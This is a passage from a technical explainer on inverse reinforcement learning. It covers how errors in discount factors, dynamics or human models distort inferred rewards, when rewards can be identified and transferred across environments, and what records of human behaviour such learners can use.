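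1. Consider all the rewards that differ from the given one only by potential shaping or by moving reward between the outcomes of an action. Pick the one with the smallest Euclidean length.
2. Divide it by its length, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and halve the Euclidean distance between the two results.

This is a STARC distance, short for "standardised reward comparison". It is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if their rankings are opposite. A reward under which all policies are equally good is 0.5 away from any reward that ranks some policies above others.

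The commuter faces the same choice every day, so the first step subtracts the average reward. Standardisation turns her true rewards of 0, −1 and −10 into 0.47, 0.34 and −0.81, and the inferred rewards of 0, −2.89 and −2.89 into 0.82, −0.41 and −0.41. The distance between the two sets is 0.46. The learner has found the best route, but by this measure its reward is almost as far from hers as a reward that is equal for every route.

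The distance is so strict because it covers every change of policy that raises the learned reward or leaves it unchanged. Up to a constant factor, it bounds the worst loss from such a change both above and below, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. The commuter's learner rates the two slower routes equally, so it might switch her from one to the other, and she could lose 9 out of a possible 10.

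### Nearly correct discount factors and dynamics

Skalse and Abate found that if the learner has the person's discount factor or the dynamics even slightly wrong, there is no guarantee that the learned reward will be less than 0.5 from the true one by this distance. They describe 0.5 as the distance between rewards that have almost nothing in common, but by their formula such rewards are about 0.71 apart. The commuter's case also shows that a reward nearly 0.5 from the true one can still lead to the best action.

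A numerical version of their example shows how a tiny error can have a large effect. A woman can walk straight home or stop at a cafe on the way, and the learner assumes her discount factor is 0.95. If a reward fits her behaviour, it fits equally well after adding 950 for entering the cafe and subtracting 1,000 for leaving it, because 950 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 0. But if her discount factor is really 0.94, these changes add 950 − 0.94 × 1,000 = 10 to the value of stopping at the cafe. If going straight home was better by 5 under the original reward, stopping at the cafe is now better by 5.

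One example about dynamics uses a slippery grid, where steering right moves the agent straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. One possible reward gives 3 for moving straight right and nothing for the diagonals. Another subtracts 3 for moving straight right and gives 3 for each diagonal. Steering right earns 1 on average under both, so we cannot tell from the agent's behaviour on this grid which reward it has. On a grid where steering always works, steering right earns 3 under the first reward and loses 3 under the second.

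These are worst cases, and a single pair of rewards like this is enough to break the guarantee. The cafe reward is also unusual, since it contains two huge amounts that almost cancel. Assumptions about the reward can exclude such cases. For example, if it is known that only one step in the environment carries any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal, so getting it wrong may do no harm.

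Milder restrictions can help too. Suppose the true reward has a 95% chance of being in a set of likely rewards, the model is robust within that set, and the learner picks a reward from the set whenever one fits. The learned reward is then close enough with at least 95% probability. It is hard to choose a set that is small enough to help but still contains the true reward.

### Small errors in the observed behaviour

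Even a learner with the right discount factor and dynamics will usually get the person's policy slightly wrong, because it estimates the policy from a limited sample. People may also depart slightly from the model in every state. Skalse and Abate prove that these small errors are certain to cause only small errors in the reward if and only if rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. They also prove that no continuous model (one in which small changes in the reward cause only small changes in the policy) meets this condition if the learner allows all rewards. The Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models are both continuous.

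The simplest reason is that some people have very weak preferences. If the driver values being parked at 0.001 per step and β = 1, she drives into the space with probability 0.5002. If she dislikes being parked by the same amount, the probability is 0.4998. These rewards are opposites, at a distance of 1, but the learner would need to see about 5 million of her choices before the typical sampling error was as small as the effect of her preference.

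Skalse and Abate accept that such faint preferences alone are not much of a worry. But requiring every reward to have a certain minimum size does not solve the problem, because one can add the same potential shaping to both of the driver's rewards until they are large enough, without changing her behaviour.

A stronger restriction does solve the problem for the Boltzmann model. The learner can first standardise the reward to remove the shaping, then assume that the size of what remains lies between two fixed limits. This rules out people whose choices are almost random and people who almost never make a mistake. In a finite environment, nearly identical policies then come from nearly identical rewards. For the driver who values being parked at 1, a one-percentage-point overestimate of how often she drives in raises the inferred advantage of driving only from 0.90 to 0.95.

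### When a better model limits the error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward by a set of parameters, θ, and study a learner that picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable. They measure reward error as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters, and model error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's policy and the model's.

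Hong and colleagues begin with a worst case for actions that vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any model and any finite record, they construct a demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the model in every state but leads the learner to a squared error of more than half the maximum. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and low numbers are better if the reward parameter θ is near 0. Her θ is near 0, but she greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. If the record consists of a single choice of 1, the learner infers that θ is near 1. The interval is so narrow that almost all her further choices would fall outside it. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice because the demonstrator would have to be biased at exactly the recorded actions.

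They then prove a guarantee under a condition called strong log-concavity. Plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameter, and the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. If this holds for every action, then

expected squared reward error ≤ (2 / c) × model error

Here the model error is an average over the states that the person visits, calculated at the true reward.

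Suppose one of two actions is better by 2, and the learner knows only that the difference is between 0 and 3. The learner assumes β = 1, but the person's β is 0.9. With unlimited data, the learner infers a difference of 1.8, so the squared error is 0.04. The model error is 0.0023 and c is 0.045, which gives a bound of 0.10. If the difference could be anything up to 10, c would be about 0.000045 and the bound would be about 102, which is useless because the squared error on that range cannot exceed 100. The bound gets worse as the range widens because someone with a very strong preference almost never picks the worse action, so it is hard to infer from her choices how strong the preference is.

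Hong and colleagues also limit the model error that results from a wrong discount factor:

model error ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

With two actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94, the formula gives 13.3, thousands of times the model error in the last example. It shows that the error goes to zero as the discount factors converge, but not that the error is small for any realistic difference between them. A similar result holds for people who are wrong about the dynamics.

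The bound doesn't quite support their conclusion that, under their condition, refining the model will steadily improve the learned reward. A better model lowers the maximum possible error, but the actual error can still rise, as Milli and Dragan's comparison of two models of teachers showed.

### Tests on grids, a lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues tested whether small errors in the model of the demonstrator cause only small errors in the inferred reward. They used three 8 × 4 grids with lava, a distant goal worth 3 and a nearer stopping point worth 1. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. The learner had to infer the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4, and it assumed a noisily optimal demonstrator. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated how often moves went wrong and headed for the goal too readily. Others used a discount factor below the true 0.98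 and tended to settle for the stopping point. In both cases, reward error grew less than proportionally with model error, and small model errors caused only small reward errors.

The results were similar in Lunar Lander, where the learner had to infer which of 32 horizontal positions the landing pad was in. The results were averaged over ten data sets of 10,000 observations each. The simulated demonstrators either misjudged the sideways thrust or had not finished learning to fly.

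In a test with human data, ten people played a version with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a single policy to imitate all ten and used it as the demonstrator. They then gave the learner a series of models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. The reward error fell as the human policy's share increased.

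This is encouraging, but the test made improvement likely. Each model in the series was a step directly toward the correct one, and the last was the demonstrator's own policy. Researchers who improve a model of real people don't know what the correct model is, and may fix one bias while leaving another that used to offset it. The learner also had only one unknown number to infer in all these tests.

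### Why the two sets of results differ

Most of the apparent conflict comes from how many unknowns the learner has to infer. In the earlier example, a person chooses between a reward of 1 now and 2 in two steps. If she is Boltzmann-rational with a discount factor of 0.94 and only the size of the later reward is unknown, a learner that assumes 0.95 infers 1.96 instead of 2. If her discount factor is 0.6, the learner infers 0.80. A small modelling error therefore causes a small reward error and a large one causes a large error, as Hong and colleagues found. But if the learner also allows any reward for the step in between, it can add amounts of any size that cancel at 0.95 but not at 0.94, as in the cafe example, so the error has no limit.

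The two sets of theorems are therefore compatible. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, which excludes potential shaping. Skalse and Abate allow every reward and ask whether the inferred one ranks policies correctly. Skalse and Abate object that the data rarely single out one reward in practice, and that rewards with similar parameters can favor very different policies. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. They measure the distance between parameters because a small difference between rewards can cause a large loss in some environments, so the loss cannot be bounded without knowing where the learner will use the reward.

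A learner of human values would have to infer far more than one number. If it represents the reward with a large neural network, it can probably express most of the cancelling rewards in Skalse and Abate's examples. Its situation is then closer to those examples, unless its designers find restrictions that exclude the cancelling rewards and keep the true one.

It is less certain that people satisfy strong log-concavity. Hong and colleagues explain that, under this condition, an action that has become less attractive as a reward rises must not become more attractive again as the reward rises further. This is plausible for simple choices. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla if the chocolate gets better. But the condition can fail when people plan. Someone might work short hours when the pay is low, long hours when it is higher, and short hours again once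 she earns enough. Hong and colleagues found that the condition fails even in a 3 × 3 grid, where moving up is best if the parameter is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

Hong and colleagues state the condition for both the person and the model. With unlimited data, however, the bound follows if the model alone satisfies it, and designers can check that. They cannot check the model error, because it depends on how well the model predicts the person's behaviour given her true reward, which they do not know. Hong and colleagues could calculate the error because they knew where the landing pad was.

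## Whether a reward learned in one environment holds in another

Behaviour in one environment fits many rewards, and rewards that lead to the same behaviour there can lead to different behaviour in another. A learned reward may therefore fail in a new environment, although people who use IRL hope it will hold where a copied policy fails.

Even when given the exact dynamics of both environments, a learner can infer the wrong reward in one and apply it in the other.

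### Rewiring a lift

A woman steps into a lift with two buttons. Button a takes her to floor X and button b to floor Y. Floor X has a cafe, and she leaves it with a coffee worth 1. Leaving floor Y is worth 0. Either way she then walks out to the street and the trip ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing a is worth 0.9 to her and pressing b is worth 0.

A learner could instead infer a reward of 0.9 for pressing button a and zero for everything else. This reward gives both buttons the same values as the true reward does, so it predicts her behaviour perfectly, including her mistakes. It is another case of potential shaping, with a potential of 1 on floor X and zero elsewhere.

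Then an electrician swaps the wires, so that a leads to Y and b leads to X. The woman would now press b. The learner knows about the swap, but its learned reward is for pressing a, so it presses a and earns nothing.

A learner with the wrong dynamics can fail even when the environment stays the same. Suppose nobody swaps the lift's wires, but the learner believes from the start that button a leads to floor Y, and it assumes that the demonstrator cares only about floors. When it sees her press a, it infers that she prefers Y. If it then acts for her under the same false belief, it presses a and gets her coffee by luck. If someone corrects its belief about the wires but not the reward, it presses b and she gets nothing.

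### What more environments can settle

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the ambiguity that more environments can remove from the ambiguity that would remain. They assume that the agent is optimal and that its reward depends only on the state.

"Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Amin and Singh, 2016) calls the permanent part of the ambiguity representational. Observing behaviour in more environments cannot determine the scale of the rewards or an added constant, or rule out a reward that is equal everywhere. The rest of the ambiguity is experimental, meaning that two rewards make the same behaviour optimal in the environments seen so far but would make different behaviour optimal in some other environment.

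Amin and Singh prove that a small, logarithmic number of experiments removes all the experimental ambiguity if the learner can set any dynamics on a given list of states and actions. A lift with three floors illustrates why so few are enough. Suppose the best floor is worth 1 to the woman and the worst 0, and the learner has to find the value of the third. It offers her a choice between one button that always goes to the third floor and another that goes to the best or the worst floor with equal probability. Her choice shows whether the third floor is worth more or less than 0.5. Each later experiment uses odds that halve the remaining range, so ten experiments narrow the value to within about a thousandth.

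Few learners have that much control over their environments. Amin and Singh give the example of a psychologist who can rebuild a maze for a mouse, but a researcher studying commuters could not rebuild a city. For a learner with a fixed set of environments, they show that choosing the most informative one each time does nearly as well as the best possible selection. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) also consider a learner that cannot choose its tasks, and show that the number of mistakes it makes is limited even if an adversary picks them.

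### Rewards that depend only on the state

A learner that can assign rewards only to floors would never have concluded that the woman likes pressing a. With β = 1, she presses a with probability 0.71. From this the learner infers that leaving X is better than leaving Y by 1, so it presses b once the wires are swapped.

Adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018, uses a classifier with separate terms for the reward and for shaping, so the learned reward need not include the shaping. They gave conditions under which the method recovers a reward that depends only on the state, up to a constant. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) found those conditions unclear about which actions must be available, and insufficient on some readings. They proved exact conditions for a demonstrator who follows the maximum-entropy model with soft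 values.

When each action has only one possible outcome, the learner can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. When outcomes are random, the same test works if every state offers as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states. Without this condition, the test can fail. For example, if there is only one action and it can lead to any state, all the states are linked, but watching the agent reveals nothing about the reward.

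In the lift, floors X and Y are linked, but the street is not linked to either. The two floors could be worth 1 and 0 to the woman, or −1 and −2 because she is running errands she dislikes. Both pairs of values predict her behaviour equally well, and both still hold after the swap. But if someone rewires button b to open the doors straight onto the street, which is worth 0, she should press a under the first pair and b under the second. Watching her in a lift that also offered the street would have shown which pair was right.

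The assumption that only states matter can be wrong, and behaviour sometimes reveals this. Cao and colleagues derive a set of equations that has a solution only if some state-only reward fits the behaviour. Suppose two buttons lead to the same floor and a person presses one of them 73% of the time. Under a state-only reward she would press each button 50% of the time, so the learner knows that something about the buttons matters to her. But a false state-only reward can also fit perfectly, as with the walker who stayed at the bottom of a hill to avoid the climb.

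### Two environments, or two degrees of patience

Cao and colleagues also considered rewards that depend on the action as well as the state. An environment with n states and k actions then has nk unknown rewards. The demonstrator's policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. Cao and colleagues prove that the n remaining unknowns are the values of the n states. For any values the learner picks, exactly one reward function fits the policy.

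Now let someone with the same reward act in a second environment. Setting β to 1, the reward for each state and action can be written in two ways, one per environment, and the two must agree:

log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] = log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)]

The learner knows both policies, both dynamics and both discount factors. It does not know the 2n state values, but it has nk equations for them. The proof that this can be enough takes three steps:

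1. Suppose two different sets of values solve the equations, and subtract one solution from the other. The policies cancel, leaving differences w₁ and w₂ that satisfy w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s′)] for every state and action.
2. Suppose the two environments differ enough that these equations force w₁ or w₂ to be the same in every state. Then the learner knows the values in that environment up to a constant.
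3. Put those values back into that environment's side of the first equation. The result is the reward, up to a constant.

The lift needs only two of these equations. Let d be how much more the woman likes pressing a than pressing b, and g how much more she likes leaving X than leaving Y. The logarithm of her odds of pressing a is d + 0.9g in the original lift and d − 0.9g in the rewired one. If she only wants coffee, the learner sees

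d + 0.9g = 0.9 and d − 0.9g = −0.9

Adding the equations gives d = 0, and subtracting them gives g = 1. The original lift gave only the first equation, which d = 0.9 and g = 0 also satisfy.

A second discount factor can also determine the reward, without any change to the environment. Someone with the same reward and a discount factor of 0.5 gives the equation d + 0.5g = 0.5, which again leads to d = 0 and g = 1. Cao and colleagues tested this on a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions. Using one policy, for a discount factor of 0.95, six runs from different starting points all reproduced the policy almost perfectly but got the reward wrong. When they added a second policy, for a discount factor of 0.25, the runs recovered the reward up to a constant, apart from numerical errors about a tenth as large as before.

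A deadline can also help identify the reward. If the woman has only one step left, the coffee comes too late to count, so her choice of button depends on d alone, whereas with two steps left it depends on d + 0.9g. Cao and colleagues prove that a single environment with a fixed end can therefore identify the reward, if the reward does not change over time, the learner knows what the final state is worth, and her possible routes are varied enough. But this relies on how people behave just before a deadline, when someone like Alice, who puts off her paper until the ninth day, departs furthest from the standard model.

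### How different the environments must be

The condition in the second step of the proof is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned it into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action, they place the matrix I − γ₁P₁ for the first environment beside I − γ₂P₂ for the second, where P₁ and P₂ hold the next-state probabilities for that action. They then stack the results for all actions into one matrix. The learner can identify the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that it has 2n − 1 linearly independent rows.

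The lift has four states, counting the street and the place where she chooses a button, so it needs a rank of 7. The original and rewired lifts together give a rank of 5. They determine d and g, but not how either floor compares with going straight to the street.

Pairs of environments often pass the test. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs with 18 states and 5 actions, and all of them passed. A pair of 100-square grids also passed. Moves went to a random neighbouring square 40% of the time in one grid and 20% in the other.

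Passing the test means that unlimited data would determine the reward, but a real learner has a limited sample. After watching 1,000 choices in each of two lifts, its estimate of the difference between the two log-odds will typically be off by about 0.1. When the true value of g is 1, this error shifts the learner's estimate of g by only 0.06 if the second lift has swapped wires, but by 5.6 if the second lift goes to the wrong floor one time in a hundred.

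Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the difference between two environments' dynamics with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to higher dimensions. The rewards that one environment leaves possible form a flat set, like a line or a plane, and the true reward lies where the sets for the two environments meet. When two lines cross at a narrow angle, a small shift in either one moves the crossing point a long way. The first principal angle between two sets of dynamics is always zero, so the second is the useful measure. The larger it is, the better the reward transfers to a new environment. Similar dynamics have only small angles between them. With a single demonstrator and no restriction on the possible rewards, exact transfer is impossible even to environments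 arbitrarily close to the original.

Learners usually have to estimate the dynamics too, which can make the rank test misleading. Two samples from the same environment almost always give slightly different estimates, so the test can pass as if the samples came from different environments. Rolland and colleagues provide a safer version that requires the estimated matrix to pass by a margin. With four actions and discount factors of 0.9, the margin must be about two and a half times the largest error in the estimated dynamics.

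### When part of the reward stays hidden

In some tasks, a learner can't fully identify the reward however many environments it sees. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any task with a variable the agent can't affect, such as the weather. A woman may love sunny days or be indifferent to them, but if she can't change the weather, a bonus for every sunny day doesn't affect her choices. The bonus would matter if she could move to a sunnier city, but an assistant that had only watched her at home wouldn't know whether to suggest the move.

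The hidden part of a reward does no harm if it never affects a choice in the new environment. Rolland and colleagues show that demonstrations in two environments are enough for a third exactly when watching an expert in the third would not narrow down the reward any further. Demonstrations in the two lifts are enough for a faulty lift that reaches the right floor 80% of the time, because only d and g matter there, but not for the lift that opens onto the street.

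In one experiment, an agent crossed a grid where wind pushed it an extra step in a random direction. Demonstrations from four experts, each facing different odds for the wind's direction, did not fully determine the reward. Adding more experts revealed nothing further about it, but a policy trained on the inferred reward was still optimal under odds that none of the four had faced.

A second experiment used a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. Data from two firms, one in more stable conditions than the other, gave a rank of 552, far below the required 799. The inferred reward was still good enough for a third firm whose productivity shocks were 15 times as large as those of the less stable firm. When Rolland and colleagues restricted the reward to a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, data from the same two firms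 identified it exactly. They took this restriction from the model that generated the data. For a person's values, someone would have to supply the list of quantities, and leaving one out could produce a precise but wrong answer.

### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

Each demonstration takes a person's time, while changing a simulator or moving the objects on a robot's table may take little effort. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore let the learner choose which environment, from a fixed list, an expert demonstrates in next.

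Their method first goes through the list in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would tell it most about the parts of the reward it is still unsure of. These are also the environments where the current reward may perform worst, since errors in those parts affect behaviour there. Once this second phase has run for at least half of the rounds, and if the learner doesn't collect too many demonstrations per round, the reward lost in the worst environment on the list is at most about

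(effective dimension × number of identifiable directions) / number of demonstrations

up to constant and logarithmic factors. The identifiable directions are the independent parts of the reward that the listed environments can reveal. The effective dimension is a similar count that also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. Twice as many demonstrations roughly halve the bound. A longer list of environments lengthens the first phase but does not otherwise weaken the guarantee. For an environment outside the list, the bound has an extra term for whatever the list cannot reveal, and more demonstrations do not reduce it.

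Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The learner could choose from 10 environments and saw 100 demonstrations. The table gives the largest loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. Rewards transferred about equally badly between any two environments in the "evenly diverse" sets, while some pairs in the "unevenly diverse" sets were much more alike than others.

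| Method | Evenly diverse | Unevenly diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice, both phases | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method that designs environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the evenly diverse sets, most of the benefit came from having several environments, and choosing among them added little. Choice mattered more when some environments were nearly redundant. With demonstrations from a single environment, copying the policy worked better in new environments than inferring a reward (last two rows), which counts against the usual argument for IRL.

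In a second test, the learner chose among 100 mazes with three goals. It needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as a learner that took the mazes in turn did with 100. This result comes from a version that omits the first phase, and the guarantee does not cover that version. The full method matched its performance after about 60 demonstrations.

The learner often picked mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. The simulated expert then wandered at random, from which the learner inferred that the expert valued all the ordinary squares equally. A person in an unsolvable maze might search one corner thoroughly or sit down and wait, and the learner would mistake this for a preference for the corner. The guarantee assumes that the expert follows the maximum-entropy model with a known β and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Villin and colleagues extend it to experts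 who depart from this model, with an added error proportional to how much worse than optimal they are.

### When there is only one environment to learn from

Often the learner has demonstrations from only one environment but must act in another. One option is to average over every reward that fits the demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, argue that picking an arbitrary fitting reward is too optimistic and that preparing for the worst one can be too cautious. Averaging needs a prior, and they show that the obvious prior, which treats every reward between −1 and 1 as equally likely, makes some policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any demonstrations. They construct a prior without this bias and calculate the average reward, or centroid.

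For an optimal expert, the centroid is 1 for the expert's action in each state she visits and 0 for every other action there. Apart from a constant, this is the reward described earlier that penalises everything the expert didn't do. For an expert who follows the maximum-entropy model, the centroid is the logarithm of each action's probability. Planning with either centroid in the original environment gives a policy that is also optimal under the true reward.

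In a new environment, the centroid favours repeating the expert's actions. Lazzati and Metelli tested it on a grid where an expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped. They then reversed the arrows, so that "right" moved the agent left. The agent still tried to choose "right" in the squares where the expert had done so. In the rewired lift, it would press a, which is correct if the person likes pressing a but wrong if they want coffee. The prior does not include the knowledge that people usually care more about coffee than about buttons. Lazzati and Metelli designed the method for learners without such knowledge, and a learner that has some should use it.

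A more precise estimate does not remove this ambiguity either. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study a learner that has demonstrations from a source environment, such as a test track, and records of how a target environment, such as a city street, responds to actions. The obvious procedure is to estimate the reward and then plan with it, but small errors in the estimate then cause proportional errors in the plan. Hao and colleagues instead solve both stages as one system of equations and prove that this cancels the proportional part of the carried-over error, although other sampling errors remain. They report that experiments in a sepsis treatment simulator agree with the theory.

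Both procedures estimate the same reward, which is chosen by convention from all those that fit. The analyst picks a reference policy and states its average reward in each state. In the lift example, suppose the reference policy is to press the two buttons equally often, and the analyst assumes that its average reward is zero in every state. Leaving either floor must then be worth 0, because there is only one way to leave, so pressing a must be worth 0.45 and pressing b −0.45. Under this reward, a is the better choice after the rewiring. The joint method would estimate the reward more accurately but still send the woman to the wrong floor. The method succeeds only if the stated averages are correct for her.

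The learner may also have to match demonstrations that are impossible in its own environment. Suppose a driver on a dry road parks successfully 95% of the time, but a learner on ice can manage at most 80%. A maximum-entropy method that fits the driver's feature totals using the icy dynamics can never reach 95%, so it keeps raising the reward for parking, and the other parts of the reward become small by comparison.

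In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2021), Viano, Huang and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much performance the learner loses when its dynamics differ from the expert's. The limit grows with the distance between the two. They also proposed a robust version of maximum-entropy IRL, which trains the policy against an opponent that can override some of its actions. In their simulations, it performed more stably than the standard method when the dynamics did not match. Their limit is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that even slightly wrong dynamics leave no useful guarantee on the learned reward, because it covers only how well the learner performs in its own environment. A reward can be good enough for that while ranking many other policies wrongly. Training against an opponent also makes the policy more cautious, which helps when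 the controls are unreliable but does not help the learner work out whether the driver liked the place or the manoeuvre.

### Whether people keep one reward across environments

All the results for several environments assume that, in every environment, the same reward produces the behaviour and the demonstrator model is correct. Cao, Rolland, Villin and their colleagues generated their experts' behaviour by computer from one reward and one model, so their experiments could not test whether these assumptions hold for people.

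The assumption fails in the rewired lift if the woman hasn't noticed that the wires are swapped, or presses a out of habit. She then presses a with probability 0.71 in both lifts, and the learner's equations become d + 0.9g = 0.9 and d − 0.9g = 0.9. The only solution is d = 0.9 and g = 0. The second environment was supposed to rule out the explanation that she likes pressing a, but it leads the learner to accept that explanation and reject the true one. More environments would not help as long as she keeps pressing a regardless of the wiring. The players who misjudged the physics of Lunar Lander and the commuters who stick to one route suggest that such cases are common.

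Three other departures have milder effects. In each row below, the woman in the first lift wants only coffee, so the correct answer is d = 0 and g = 1.

| What differs in the second case | Inferred d | Inferred g |
|---|---|---|
| She is half as reliable in the unfamiliar, rewired lift | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Another person uses the rewired lift and doesn't care for coffee | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Another person uses the original lift with a discount factor of 0.5, but the learner assumes 0.6 | −0.30 | 1.33 |

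The learner could not detect a broken assumption from the data here, because the two equations with two unknowns always have a solution. With more actions or more environments, there are more equations than unknowns, so a broken assumption can produce a contradiction. Under Cao and colleagues' theorem, either the learner identifies the reward up to a constant or no reward fits both policies. In the second row, the inferred reward implies that the woman will press a 67% of the time in a lift that reaches the right floor four times in five. She would actually press it 63% of the time, and a few thousand observations would reveal the difference.

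Rolland and colleagues suggest observing a single expert whose environment changes over time, which avoids the differences between people. They consider this especially relevant to economics and finance, where conditions change constantly. The method works only if the expert learns about each change and adjusts to it before the learner counts her behaviour as evidence. Her preferences must also stay the same, but a new environment may change them. For example, someone who moves from a city to a village may come to like quiet.

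Economists make a similar assumption when they predict the effects of a new policy. Cao and colleagues cite Lucas's 1976 argument that people change their decision rules when government policy changes, so a forecaster who has only fitted their past behaviour will be wrong about the new policy. To predict the effect of a new tax on share trading, the forecaster must know investors' preferences, and those preferences must stay the same after the tax is introduced. Rolland and colleagues note that empirical studies often reject simple reward functions and find that people have behavioural biases. They prove their theorems for a broader family of noisy demonstrators than the maximum-entropy model, but leave open whether any member of that family describes people better.

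A researcher can test whether a learned reward holds in a new environment by holding back one environment. The learner infers a reward from the others and predicts what the person will do in the last one, and the researcher compares this prediction with what she does. The test is most useful if the held-back environment changes what the actions lead to. Suppose a person presses button A in a lift because it takes her to the coffee, but the learner infers that she likes the button itself. Its predictions would be correct in every lift with the same wiring, so the test needs a lift where button A leads elsewhere. The person must also know about the new wiring, since otherwise she would still press button A, as the learner predicted.

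## Which records of human behaviour can be used, and how much they cover

To test a reward in a held-back environment, a researcher needs records of what the same person did and knew in several environments. People leave an enormous number of records of their behaviour, but very few are this complete. Most omit something that IRL needs or cover only a small part of life.

### Demonstrations, logs and stories

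| Kind of record | What it contains | Who or what is missing | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations made for the purpose | States and actions, logged by instruments | People the researchers did not recruit, and tasks they did not set | People's time |
| Online logs | The page on the screen, clicks and scrolling | People who rarely use computers, and life offline | Cleaning the data and protecting privacy |
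| Books and film | Selected moments, in words or pictures | The steps in between, and people nobody wrote about or filmed | Working out who did what |

Purpose-made demonstrations fit the assumptions of IRL best, but each hour of them takes at least an hour of somebody's time. They also leave out choices that the task doesn't involve, so the Minecraft play that OpenAI paid for doesn't show how the players would choose between a career and a family.

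Logs of computer use are far more plentiful. Steinhardt and Evans point out that Facebook has trillions of data points on its users and can store both the page a person saw and what she clicked. Similar records could be kept of anything people do on a computer. But many people have little access to a computer, and clicks are a poor guide to what someone enjoys doing outdoors. Logs can also leave out the purpose of an activity. A student may read course notes online most days, then sit the exam in a hall and get an internship through a conversation. An algorithm trained only on the reading logs may infer that she reads the notes for pleasure.

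Books and films cover more of life, but they don't separate states from actions or supply the dynamics. Even if every action were labelled perfectly, fiction would pose a further problem because the author chose what the characters do. A character may go down to the cellar alone only because the author wanted suspense.

### What competent people never show

Skilled drivers rarely skid, so a thousand hours of their driving may contain no skids. A dataset's coverage is the set of states and actions it includes. A learner that can't collect more data is limited to the coverage it has, a problem that Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) study in *Offline Inverse RL*.

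Lazzati and colleagues first change the definition of the feasible reward set. The usual definition requires the expert's behaviour to be optimal in every state, including states she never reaches. Theirs requires only that it be optimal from her starting state, so the learner doesn't need to know, for example, how a driver would handle a skid that never happens.

The learner still needs to know where her rejected actions would have led, since it has to compare them with the actions she took. If nobody in the data took them, it can't find out. Lazzati and colleagues therefore define two sets of rewards that it can learn:

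- The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that explain the expert's behaviour wherever the unseen actions lead.
- The super-feasible set contains the rewards that explain it for at least one possible destination.

The true feasible set lies between these two, and they prove that the data allow no tighter limits.

For example, a woman at a junction always takes the main road, which leads to a bakery, rather than the lane, which leads to a park. The learner has never seen anyone take the lane and knows only that it leads to either the bakery or the park. The rewards of driving on the main road and the lane are m and l, and the rewards of reaching the bakery and the park are b and p.

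| Set of rewards | Condition |
|---|---|
| True feasible set | m + b ≥ l + p |
| Sub-feasible set | m + b ≥ l + p and m + b ≥ l + b |
| Super-feasible set | m + b ≥ l + p or m + b ≥ l + b |

Suppose she dislikes the traffic on the main road (m = −1), doesn't mind the lane (l = 0), and values the bakery at 3 and the park at 0. She is right to take the main road, which gives her 2, while the lane gives her 0. But this reward is not in the sub-feasible set, because the lane would be the better choice if it led to the bakery. The condition m + b ≥ l + b means m can't be lower than l. So a learner that accepts only rewards that are certain to fit must infer that she likes the main road at least as much as the lane.

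Lazzati and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the only data come from an expert who never varies her actions. Every reward function that is certain to fit her behaviour gives her chosen action at least as much immediate reward as any action she rejected. The learner therefore can't be sure that she ever accepts a lower immediate reward for a later benefit, which makes IRL little better than copying her.

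A second dataset can solve this problem. If a delivery driver takes the lane, the learner finds out where it leads without needing to know anything about his preferences. But his trips can't show what the woman would do once she reached the park. An expert who makes random mistakes would also take the lane sometimes, but perhaps not often enough. If the lane is worse by 10 and β = 1, she takes it about once in 22,000 trips.

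### How many demonstrations are enough

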